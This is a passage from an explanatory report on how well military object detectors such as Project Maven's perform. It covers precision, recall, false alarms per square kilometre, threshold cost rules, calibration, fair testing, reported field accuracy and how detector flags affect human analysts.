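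Average precision (AP) is convenient for comparing models because nobody has to choose a threshold. But an analyst works at one threshold, and AP doesn't measure how the detector performs there. In the truck example, the detector could add a thousand wrong boxes with scores below the other six, and its AP would still be 0.60. If the threshold were low enough to show those boxes, the analyst would have a thousand more flags to check.

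Two detectors can have the same mAP even if one misses many objects and the other raises many false alarms. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) makes this point about underwater cameras, where a detector with high recall and low precision is better for spotting an invasive species early. Averaging over classes also hides failures. A detector with an AP of 0.9 on each of nine vehicle classes has an mAP of 0.81 even if it never finds the tenth class, rocket launchers. Overall recall can look even better, because common objects dominate it. In *ROD-Dataset*, people and cars make up 36% of the test objects, and a model could miss every fire hydrant and still have strong overall recall.

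### Ten thousand square kilometres

Recall and false alarms per square kilometre are the most informative pair of figures for a search of a large area. For video, the second figure is false alarms per hour. Unlike precision, these rates don't change merely because the objects become rarer.

The table compares two thresholds for the same imaginary detector, applied to the area from earlier with 200 vehicles in 10,000 square kilometres. In this example, an analyst needs 20 seconds to check a flag.

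| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| False alarms per square kilometre | 10 | 0.1 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 100 |
| False flags | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.16% | 9% |
| Time to check every flag | 556 hours | 6 hours |
| Vehicles missed by the detector | 40 | 100 |

At the low threshold, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 14 weeks to check the flags, and only one flag in 626 would be correct. At the high threshold, she could finish in a day, but the detector would miss half the vehicles.

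The developers might never have seen such low precision. Suppose they tested the detector, at the low threshold, on 20 square kilometres of vehicle parks that also held 200 vehicles. With the same recall and rate of false alarms, it would produce 160 correct flags and 200 false ones, a precision of 44%. The same detector has lower precision in the field because there is far more empty ground on which it can make mistakes.

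Checking even 100,000 false flags could take less work than searching all the imagery. *SIMPL* (2021), a study of detection in overhead imagery, calculated that its typical box covered 40 by 40 metres, or 0.16% of a square kilometre. At ten false alarms per square kilometre, the analyst would inspect only about 1.6% of the imagery, but she would spend 200 seconds on each square kilometre. If she could search the same area without flags in 180 seconds, the low threshold would waste her time.

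How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on the size of the search. *SaRNet* (2021), which uses satellite images for search and rescue, sets its threshold by the density of detections on the map and treats 20 per square kilometre as a reasonable maximum. For a search of 50 square kilometres, that means 1,000 detections and less than six hours of checking. The same density over 10,000 square kilometres would produce 200,000 detections.

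Users with large areas to watch often prefer fewer flags. The ship detectors in *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023), built for ocean conservation, favour precision over recall because users asked for it. The software discards detections that are under clouds or coincide with marine structures. This removes many false alarms, but it could also remove a real ship moored at an oil platform. A recall figure reflects that miss only if the testers count the ship among the objects the system should have found.

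### Where to set the threshold

The choice between the table's two columns depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A simple rule applies if the detector can give the probability, p, that an object is real.

Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Showing the object costs C_false if it isn't real, so the expected cost of showing it is (1 − p) × C_false. Hiding it costs C_miss if it is real, so the expected cost of hiding it is p × C_miss. Showing is cheaper when

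p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging an object is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 0.01, which might suit a search for missile launchers in stored imagery. If a false alarm is nine times worse, as it could be when a flag is used to nominate a target, the threshold rises to 0.9.

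*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) expresses the same rule using λ, the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss. The user chooses λ, and the software keeps a box if p is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ). In the table, moving from the high threshold to the low one finds 60 more vehicles and adds 99,000 false flags, or 1,650 for each extra vehicle. At 20 seconds per flag, that is about nine hours of checking for each extra vehicle. Most commanders would spend that long to find a missile launcher, but few would do so for a delivery truck.

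Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule and warned against measuring different costs from different baselines. He found this mistake in a well-known dataset on German bank loans. An intelligence agency could make a similar mistake by counting checking time only for false alarms, since a correct flag also takes 20 seconds to check. It can correct this by subtracting those 20 seconds from the cost of a miss, because analysts spend no time checking an object that isn't flagged.

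The rule also assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, however many there are. That assumption fails when the team has more flags than it has time to check. The team should then rank the flags by the expected value of checking each one and work down the list.

### When 0.8 doesn't mean 80%

The cost rule needs a probability, and a confidence score often isn't one. A detector is well calibrated if its boxes with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, testers sort the boxes into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its precision. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each group:

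ECE = Σ (boxes in group ÷ all boxes) × |precision of group − average score of group|

Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes with an average score of 0.9, of which 60 are right, and 300 with an average score of 0.3, of which 90 are right. The gap between average score and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second. Weighted by the number of boxes in each group, these gaps give an ECE of only 0.075, even though four in ten of the boxes an analyst would trust most are wrong.

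Other calibration measures take the boxes into account. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) uses one that also compares boxes by their position and size. Another includes how well the boxes fit. It ignores misses, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, so a detector that finds only one truck in ten can still be perfectly calibrated by this measure.

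A change in the base rate is enough to make good scores misleading. Elkan worked out the correction, which is easiest to write with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × [b′ ÷ (1 − b′)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]

Here b is the share of candidate objects that were real in the original images, and b′ is the share in the new ones. Suppose half the candidates were real in the original images and the scores were well calibrated there, so that a score of 0.8 meant odds of 4 to 1 that the object was real. If only one candidate in a thousand is real in the new area, those odds fall to about 0.004, and roughly one in 250 boxes with that score is correct. A team that considered the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at 0.5 and show these boxes, although almost all of them are wrong.

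Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportions of real objects and lookalikes have changed, not their appearance. Often their appearance changes too. Taylor and colleagues used images taken from cars and aimed to miss no more than 20% of objects. A threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night, and lowering it enough to return to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

In unfamiliar settings, a detector's confidence scores can become too high or too low, and the error can differ by class, object size and region, according to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) found a bias related to box size, so the same score can mean different things for a large ship and a small boat. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that calibration improved when new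 images made the task easier and worsened when they made it harder, with no sign of the worsening in the scores. The detectors were also more overconfident on objects they had never learned.

Engineers can correct scores with labelled images from the new setting, or train the detector to give better ones. Training can make the scores worse if it uses the wrong definition of a correct detection. When Zhang and Su trained a detector to match its scores to the usual IoU test, its calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076 on the images where people stood out least. The detector had learned to give low scores to people who appeared small, even when it had located them well. Training with Zhang and Su's distance-based definition reduced the error.

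Pierson writes that intelligence agencies have little doctrine on confidence scores or on how a finished report should reflect machine uncertainty. An analyst who sees "0.8" on a bounding box may have no agreed way to decide whether it supports "probably", "possibly" or no conclusion at all.

### A fair test

All these measures depend on the test images. If engineers divide video frames at random between training and testing, nearly identical pictures of the same truck will end up in both sets. The detector can then score well by recognising that truck. A fair test uses images from places and dates absent from the training data.

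*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) reports a blind test on fracking wells in North Dakota, with recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.85. The system also searched 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania in two hours and marked 3,200 wells. If the North Dakota precision held there, about 480 of those would be wrong, or one false alarm per 250 square kilometres. That rate is far better than those in either column of the table above. It shows that searching a huge area can work well for some objects, but wells are large and are not hidden under camouflage nets.

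Testers also need separate results for each class, sensor, type of weather, time of day and object size. *Zephyron* sensibly adds that each group must contain enough independent evidence, which is hard to get for rare objects. Even if a detector finds all 20 launchers in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Scoring a detector on every frame of a video counts the same object many times, which makes the evidence look larger than it is. Suppose a detector finds one truck in every frame of a minute-long, 1,800-frame clip but misses nine other trucks that appear for 20 frames each. It has found 91% of the truck images but only 10% of the trucks. The second figure is the useful one for an analyst who needs to know how many trucks went past. *Zephyron* avoids this problem by counting each encounter with an object once.

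Detectors should also be tested on images that contain no targets. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports tests of detectors on images without people. At a threshold of 0.25, the GLIP model drew about 21 false "person" boxes per image, and at least one in every image. Detectors with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise, according to the same study. Pierson writes that images without the target often matter as much as images with it, and that agencies must validate a model used for targeting across sensors, conditions and time.

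The hardest problem is objects that nobody labelled. Suppose an area holds 200 vehicles, but the people preparing the test spot only 160. The detector finds 128 of those and five of the other 40. Its measured recall is 80%, its true recall is 66.5%, and the five unlabelled vehicles it found count as false alarms. The people and the detector are likely to miss the same well-hidden vehicles, so the test will usually overstate the detector's performance where camouflage works. Testers can avoid the problem by parking vehicles in known places before the aircraft flies over, but this is expensive and covers only the kinds of hiding they think of.

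Even a good test becomes outdated as the imagery changes. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three open-source tools that warn when new drone imagery differs from the training images. It reports a trade-off between how well the tools detect a change and how quickly they run, which matters on a drone with little computing power. Engineers can learn from such a warning that snow now covers the ground, but not how many trucks the detector is missing because of it.

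To find that out, someone has to label recent imagery, including imagery the detector didn't flag. *SaRNet* suggests that a small labelled sample from the new area is enough to estimate recall and the density of detections. That may be true where objects are common. In the example above there is one vehicle per 50 square kilometres, so people would have to search a random sample of about 5,000 square kilometres to find 100 vehicles, which is half the area the detector was supposed to search.

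### Who checks the detectors

In August 2024, the NGA announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). The agency wanted to set a government standard for judging their robustness and reliability (DefenseScoop, 2024). It was also preparing an imagery-labelling contract that could exceed $700 million (Federal News Network, 2024). Labels on that scale could support much better tests, provided the agency withholds some of them from developers.

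According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the methods a program uses to develop and test its models. A sound method makes a good detector more likely, but a user still needs the recall and false alarm rate for her own objects and region. An advantage of judging the method is that an agency that trusts a team's methods could in principle let the team retrain an approved model without starting accreditation again.

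By May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day accreditation process, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Companies that pass could have an advantage in winning contracts. The article doesn't give the pass marks or the number of models accredited. It is unclear whether Maven's own models will need NGA accreditation after the program's move to the Pentagon's AI office.

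Pierson would rather judge new systems in real missions than by abstract metrics. She has a point, since none of the measures above accounts for the analyst, the display or the time available. But analysts seldom learn from a mission which objects everyone missed, so tests with known objects are still needed.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's office for realistic tests of whole systems. Congress created it in 1983, and it reports to lawmakers each year on major weapon programs. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. He said the cuts would reduce bureaucracy and improve efficiency. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the Pentagon also ended the office's work with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research centre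 that supported it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. It oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked expertise in the systems they oversaw. The break in the research centre's work disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told the auditors that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. GAO looked at weapon programs in general, so its findings don't show how much testing of Maven or other detectors has suffered.

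## How reliable have detectors been in real missions?

The Pentagon has not published a systematic record of how well Maven's detectors work in the field. About a dozen figures have become public since 2017. Officials gave some of them in speeches, and most of the others come from a 2024 Bloomberg article and a 2026 book by one journalist, Katrina Manson. When several outlets print the same number, they are usually repeating her reporting.

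Some of the secrecy is reasonable. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University paper on how the Army developed the Maven Smart System, leaves out the details of the system because it is still in use. An enemy who knew that a detector failed in snow could wait for snow before moving. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the numbers, most of which are given without a definition.

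### The first trials

The earliest figures date from December 2017, when Maven's software began combat trials on video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. The Government Executive article on the trial put the software's accuracy at about 60% at first and about 80% roughly a week later. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats the 80% figure and says the software was identifying people, vehicles and different types of building.

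The team halved the error rate in a week, which is impressive, but they did it by retraining the software during the trial. The result shows how well the software could adapt to one area and gives little evidence of how it would perform in another. It is also unclear whether "accuracy" meant precision or recall.

Manson's account of early use is less flattering. Kraus reports from her book that more than half of the detections were wrong. Both accounts could be true. Suppose a video shows 100 people and vehicles. The software marks 80 of them, but also draws 100 boxes around bushes and shadows. It has found 80% of the objects, and 56% of its boxes are wrong. The accounts may also describe different deployments, since Trajectory Magazine places the trial in the Middle East and Manson places the first deployment in Somalia.

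In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. The software there mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), a review of Manson's book first published in The Economist. The software improved, and the review gives a 70% success rate for models used in Afghanistan.

The review also describes a case where Maven was faster than a person. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. It had taken the analyst 40 seconds to see him. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is a good argument for flags, because 40 seconds is a long time when a strike is imminent. But the team chose a video it knew contained a shepherd, and nobody has said how many rocks and trees the software mistakenly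 marked in the same clip.

### From Afghanistan to Ukraine

The models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson gave a similar figure, "30 percent accuracy or lower", in an interview with The Wire China and said the objects differed as well as the background.

Detectors also did badly when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. American staff collected more satellite images, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, then pressed their suppliers for better models. Some of the retraining happened overnight, as Bateman and Manson discuss. The scores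 began to recover, although Manson doesn't say how far.

By May, about ten weeks after the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was often passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. Kraus reports that it shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. These numbers show that people found the system useful, but they are poor evidence of how reliable the detector was, because soldiers chose which locations to pass on. To judge that, we would need to know how many flags the soldiers rejected and how many of the 267 locations held Russian equipment.

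According to the review in The Economist, long after Maven arrived in Ukraine it was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, the same rate as the imaginary low-threshold detector in the previous section. At that rate, the software would produce 4,000 false flags each time it searched a 20-by-20-kilometre stretch of front. An analyst who needs 20 seconds per flag would take about 22 hours to dismiss them. The system that searched Pennsylvania for fracking wells made roughly one false alarm per 250 square kilometres, if its test precision held there, so Maven's rate was about 2,500 times higher.

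That comparison is a little unfair, because wells don't move or hide. The figure of ten false detections per square kilometre is also impossible to judge without knowing what share of the real tanks Maven found at the same threshold. If its users had set a low threshold to miss as few tanks as possible, that many false detections might have been acceptable.

The locations were also off by as much as 50 metres in Ukraine, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a University of Texas commentary on Manson's book. The commentary gives only the worst case, so the typical error could have been much smaller.

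### Soldiers at 84%, Maven at 60%

The best-known comparison between Maven and people appeared in Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven's rate was closer to 60%.

Later accounts differ on when Maven does worse. York (2024), writing in the Kyiv Independent, says its score dropped to 30% in snow. Air Force Times says it fell below 30% in adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility, and describes the numbers as Pentagon data. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the success rate dropped outside deserts because the training data emphasised desert settings. These accounts are compatible, since snow is bad weather and snowy terrain doesn't look like desert. But all three rely on the same Bloomberg article, so their agreement doesn't make the numbers more reliable.

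The comparison doesn't show whether the soldiers and the software examined the same images, how long the soldiers had, or how often each mistook something else for a tank. If someone had already cropped each picture around a vehicle, the test would have measured the ability to recognize tanks but not to find them.

Even if we accept the figures, they don't measure how well soldiers and Maven would do together. Out of 100 tanks, the soldiers would find 84 on their own, and Maven would find 60. If the soldiers search all the imagery and also look at Maven's flags, the team will find between 84 and 100 tanks, depending on how many both would miss. If they look only at the flags, the team will find between 44 and 60, or at most 30 in snow. All these numbers assume that the flags don't change how carefully the soldiers look.

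The 84% figure is valuable because human baselines are scarce. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software could search areas too large for any person and pass its findings to someone to check. This is a good point, because finding 60% of the tanks in a region where nobody else is looking is far better than finding none.

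The NGA's claim that its models meet or exceed human performance could be true despite these figures, because the models may have improved since 2024.

### Newer claims about speed and volume

Since 2025, officials have talked more about speed and volume than accuracy. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said that during an exercise one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Army's V Corps also claims significant benefits from Maven, mainly faster and better decisions, in *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from DVIDS, the military's own media service.

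Whitworth also said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. This is a real gain if the detector rarely misses anything. But if it misses a lot, analysts who get through more imagery by spending less time on unflagged pictures will miss more too, and the 40% figure doesn't show whether this happened.

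The largest numbers come from an NGA official interviewed in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026). The official said that with computer vision the United States could hit 1,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100, and that adding large language models raised the number to 5,000. The second increase isn't evidence of better detection, because the language models speed up other steps and don't find objects in images. If the share of mistaken targets stayed the same, hitting 5,000 targets a day instead of 100 would mean 50 times as many mistakes.

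The most recent public evidence about detector accuracy is on ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train detectors on them. The Pentagon later showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a detector that, Manson told Bateman, could "sometimes" recognise a Chinese destroyer. In June 2026 she told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. On some drone boats with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

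The NGA's accreditation scheme may eventually produce better reliability figures. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that the agency ran a campaign to accredit computer vision models until 21 July. If the agency tests many models on the same images and publishes the results, outsiders could at last compare them.

### The Air Force's missile test

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test that went badly wrong. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives the fullest account, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) published a summary.

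The Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program on data from two sensors. The program did well with the first sensor, which looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was right about 25% of the time with the second, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said, which probably means its average confidence score was about 0.9. A score of 0.9 should mean odds of 9 to 1 that a detection is right. The real odds were 1 to 3, so a score of 0.9 overstated them by a factor of 27.

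Even a cautious threshold of 0.9, suited to nominating targets, could have let through many detections, three in four of them wrong. The analyst couldn't have noticed the problem from the scores, which looked the same as those from a detector that was working well.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in the test, so it can't show which change made the detector perform worse. Simpson didn't say how many images the Air Force used. Air Force Times later described the result as performance "in real conditions", but Defense One presents it as a test of an experimental program, and there is no sign that anyone used that program in a mission.

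Simpson said "that's not the algorithm's fault" because "we fed it the wrong training data". He is right that overhead images of missiles would probably have raised the 25%, but they wouldn't have fixed the confidence scores. A detector could still give wrong answers with high confidence on the next unfamiliar sensor's images, and the Air Force can't train it on every view it will meet. Simpson didn't think the Air Force should give up on target detection.

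### Unfamiliar places and scarce examples

The failures in the Philippines and in the Air Force test are examples of domain shift, a difference between the images a detector was trained on and the images it processes in use. A detector learns whatever separates objects from the background in its training images. A dark upright shape against yellow dust may be enough to identify a person in a desert, but not in a jungle, where dark upright shapes are everywhere.

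If domain shift causes a detector to stop recognising vehicles, the analyst may not realise it, because her screen looks almost empty, just as it would if the vehicles had left. She is more likely to notice false detections, such as boxes drawn around rocks.

Newer models learn from far more pictures than Maven's early ones did, but Tsourveloudis still found the same problem when testing open-vocabulary detectors on aerial images. An agency would probably get better results by adapting these detectors, but it would still face the original difficulty of getting suitable images.

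Training one of Maven's algorithms could take 10,000 accurately labeled images, which are hardest to get for rare objects. As Defense One points out, the Air Force can't photograph more Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles as easily as a self-driving car company can photograph more pedestrians. The Air Force may have plenty of pictures of the missiles from overhead but almost none from other angles, because nobody needed them before.

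The military sometimes collected data but didn't keep it in a usable form. The Maven team was offered several years of old drone video stored in cupboards, but couldn't make it work with current systems. When the team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

A detector that has seen too few examples of a rare object may miss it or label it as something more common. Some destroyed tanks in Ukraine, for example, have lost their turrets. If the software labels one of these wrecks "tank", the label is arguably correct, but a commander counting surviving tanks will get the wrong number and may even order a second attack on the wreck.

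Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. This gives a detector more angles and backgrounds to learn from. But if the developers don't know what a new missile launcher looks like from above, their synthetic launchers may be wrong in the same way every time.

### Small objects, bad weather and hiding

A T-72 tank is about 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, about the sharpest that companies commonly sell, it fills roughly 23 by 12 pixels, or 276 in total. If trees hide half of the tank, only 138 of those pixels show it, and the detector may give it a low score, split it into two smaller objects, or miss it.

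The newest YOLO detectors learn from small objects that earlier versions could skip in training. Part of detectors' apparent weakness on small objects also comes from a scoring test that is too strict for tiny bounding boxes. But better training can't recover the half of a tank that is hidden under trees, so the agency needs another angle or another kind of sensor to see it.

Weather also reduces the number of useful pixels. Snow covers a vehicle's markings and makes its roof look like the ground. Clouds can hide the vehicle completely from an ordinary camera, although radar can penetrate them. Darkness is a problem too, as Taylor and colleagues found with images taken from cars.

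Seasons cause the same problem more slowly. A detector retrained on Ukrainian snow in February has to work over green fields in May, when leaves hide vehicles parked under trees that were bare in winter. If the analyst sees fewer flags in spring, she has to work out whether the enemy has moved or is hidden by the leaves.

An enemy, unlike the weather, can study the detector and respond. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company Aero Center builds partly autonomous attack drones, told Military Times in the article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This admission is fairly credible because he has a commercial reason to praise the technology, but it is one man's estimate for his own systems. He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, where forces are moving and can't hide.

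Decoys cause the opposite error. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first of the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, in late 2020. Soldiers and marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank sitting in the open at their base in North Carolina. This was a success for the exercise, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and a detector that labels it "tank" is wrong.

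A good decoy looks the same on the screen as a real tank. The detector may give it a high score, and a person looking at the same image might also mistake it for a tank. Other evidence can help distinguish the two, such as engine heat, tracks in the mud, or a tank that hasn't moved for a month, but an analyst who has 20 seconds per flag will rarely have time to look for that evidence.

### Labels that are wrong or out of date

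All these detectors depend on people to label the training images. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services. Manson told The Wire China that the volunteers were inconsistent and that some got so fed up they wrote expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results. She says problems with labelling remain.

Bad labels are hard to notice when the same people label both the training data and the test data. If they often mark fuel trucks as missile launchers, the detector will learn to do the same, and the test will count those detections as correct.

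Correct labels can also become outdated. Pierson, the former director for analysis at the NGA, warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. The detector may then miss a modified vehicle, or keep applying the old label with as much confidence as before.

A database of targets can go out of date in a similar way. If a building listed as a barracks has since become a school, even a perfect object detector might not reveal the error. It is designed to recognise a building, so someone has to check what the building is used for now.

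### Is the technology mature?

Pierson nevertheless argues that computer vision "is mature" and that the remaining barriers are mainly institutional, including secrecy, slow purchasing and a culture that rewards analysts for looking at images themselves. Her claim is mainly about detecting changes in a place by comparing it with an earlier baseline, and about following vehicles, ships and launchers over time.

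Companies around the world use computer vision to monitor crops, infrastructure and shipments. In Ukraine, analysts used it with commercial imagery to track Russian forces. China uses it to watch ships in the South China Sea. Pierson says China's advantage there comes from constant, automatic change detection and doesn't require classifying every vessel perfectly. That is plausible, because a commander who learns that twenty ships have left a harbour can act before anyone has identified each one.

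These examples show that the software is useful, but not how often it is wrong. A farmer whose software misreads a field can walk over and look, and nobody is trying to deceive him.

Pierson compares imagery analysis to radiology, where software can look for tumours first and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. The comparison supports her view that software and people can share the work. But hospitals take scans under controlled conditions and often learn later whether a patient had a tumour, while analysts depend on the weather and the satellite's orbit for their images and may never learn what was actually there.

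She also argues that agencies hold software to a higher standard than people. The Bloomberg figures give her some support. The soldiers failed to identify about one tank in six, and this error rate has not led to calls for the Army to stop using soldiers to look at images.

She mainly recommends that machines search first by default and that analysts have to justify scanning images by hand. How well this would work depends on the detector's miss rate. If it finds 95% of the tanks, analysts can spend their time on better questions. At 60%, four tanks in ten would go unflagged, and no one would be looking for them by default.

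Manson is more sceptical. In the excerpt from her book, she calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool with considerable limits to its usefulness and reliability". She can point to the Philippines, Ukraine and the ship detectors as evidence. She also told Bateman that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the Pentagon's autonomous drones, partly because Maven's software was hard to fit onto so many kinds of drone.

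Most of her numbers are several years old, and the field has changed enormously since then. A detector built in 2026 would not necessarily do as badly in snow as one built in 2021. Several of the failures also became much less severe after retraining. But no public figure shows a current detector doing well on its first day in an unfamiliar place.

Both sides accept that detectors can fail in new settings and that retraining helps. Pierson blames institutions for slow retraining, arguing that developers could update the models quickly if they had the data and the permission. A sceptic would say that a detector that needs new data from every battlefield isn't reliable yet. Manson's point about timing supports the sceptic. The first few days of a war over Taiwan might matter most, and a detector that recovered in the third week would be too late to help during them.

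Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, pushed to use minimally tested systems in real wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve them and to build trust among the people who would use them. The 2017 trial and Ukraine support his argument about improvement, since the software got better quickly there. The evidence from Somalia on trust is mixed. Analysts there switched the software off at first, and it gained acceptance only after Maven sent someone to work alongside them.

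The best way to settle the dispute would be to take a current detector to a place absent from its training data, hide a known number of vehicles there, and publish the results. The useful numbers would be the share of vehicles it found on the first day, its false alarms per square kilometre, and how many days it took to recover after retraining. The Pentagon could do this on its own training ranges and disguise the details that would help an enemy.

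How accurate a detector needs to be depends on the mission. Manson told Hendrix that people had said to her they would accept more errors in a war at sea, because a weapon that misses there hits water, while in a city it hits civilians. The level of detail required also matters. All the public figures for Maven's accuracy on land cover broad categories, such as people, vehicles, buildings and tanks, and none measures how well it can tell one model of tank from another.

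Identifying a tank's model is much harder, and as Pierson points out, targeting can depend on it. The T-72 and the T-90, for example, have similar hulls, and many of the differences are in the turret and its fittings. A fitting half a metre wide spans fewer than two pixels in a 30-centimetre satellite image. Suppose a detector finds 60% of the tanks and names the right model for 70% of those. It has correctly identified only 42% of all the tanks and given another 18% the wrong model name. If the display shows a single confidence score for "T-90", the analyst can't tell whether it measures how likely the object is to be a T-90 or only how likely it is to be a tank.

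## Do flags help analysts find more, and when do they make them miss things?

An analyst can miss a truck by never looking at it or by mistaking it for something else. A flag changes where she looks and what she expects to see.

### Sensitivity and the willingness to say yes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar engineers in the 1950s, separates two factors that a count of misses combines. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell a real object from a lookalike, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence the person requires before judging an object to be real.

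d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real trucks that she reports, and F is the share of lookalikes that she reports as trucks. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

Suppose one analyst reports 80% of the trucks and 20% of the lookalikes, which gives her a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. A colleague reports only 50% of the trucks but 5% of the lookalikes. His d′ is about 1.64, so he can tell trucks from lookalikes almost as well as she can. He misses more trucks because his criterion is stricter, at 0.82. Asking him to report doubtful cases would help him more than improving his eyesight.

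The best criterion depends on the base rate. If half the objects are trucks, a c of 0 gives the most correct answers. If only one in a hundred is a truck, almost every doubtful shape is a lookalike, so someone with a d′ of 1.68 would be right most often by reporting just 3% of the trucks. That person would be right about 99% of the time but nearly useless for finding trucks. People do report a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, though the shift is usually less extreme.

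### Long watches and rare targets

To study wartime radar watches, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Later researchers attributed some of the decline to people needing more evidence before reporting a jump, and some to people becoming less able to detect one.

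Radiologists also searched images less systematically as mental fatigue built up, according to research cited in the survey *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025).

Even rested observers miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, in *Characterizing Human Performance*, attribute this mainly to a learned bias, in which people notice that targets hardly ever appear and become less willing to report one.

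Even experienced readers are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of screening mammograms, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). *The message matters* (2024) cites evidence that rarity causes expert readers in a working clinic to miss cancers, and repeats an estimate that readers miss 20% to 40% of cancers at the initial screening.

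Targets are even rarer among the images a detector leaves unflagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 satellite images contain a missile launcher, and a detector flags 40 of those and 60 empty ones. The other 900 images contain ten launchers, so only 1.1% of them have one, compared with 5% of the full set. A better detector would leave even fewer launchers in the unflagged images, making the analyst's own search more like the rare-target search in which Wolfe's volunteers did worst.

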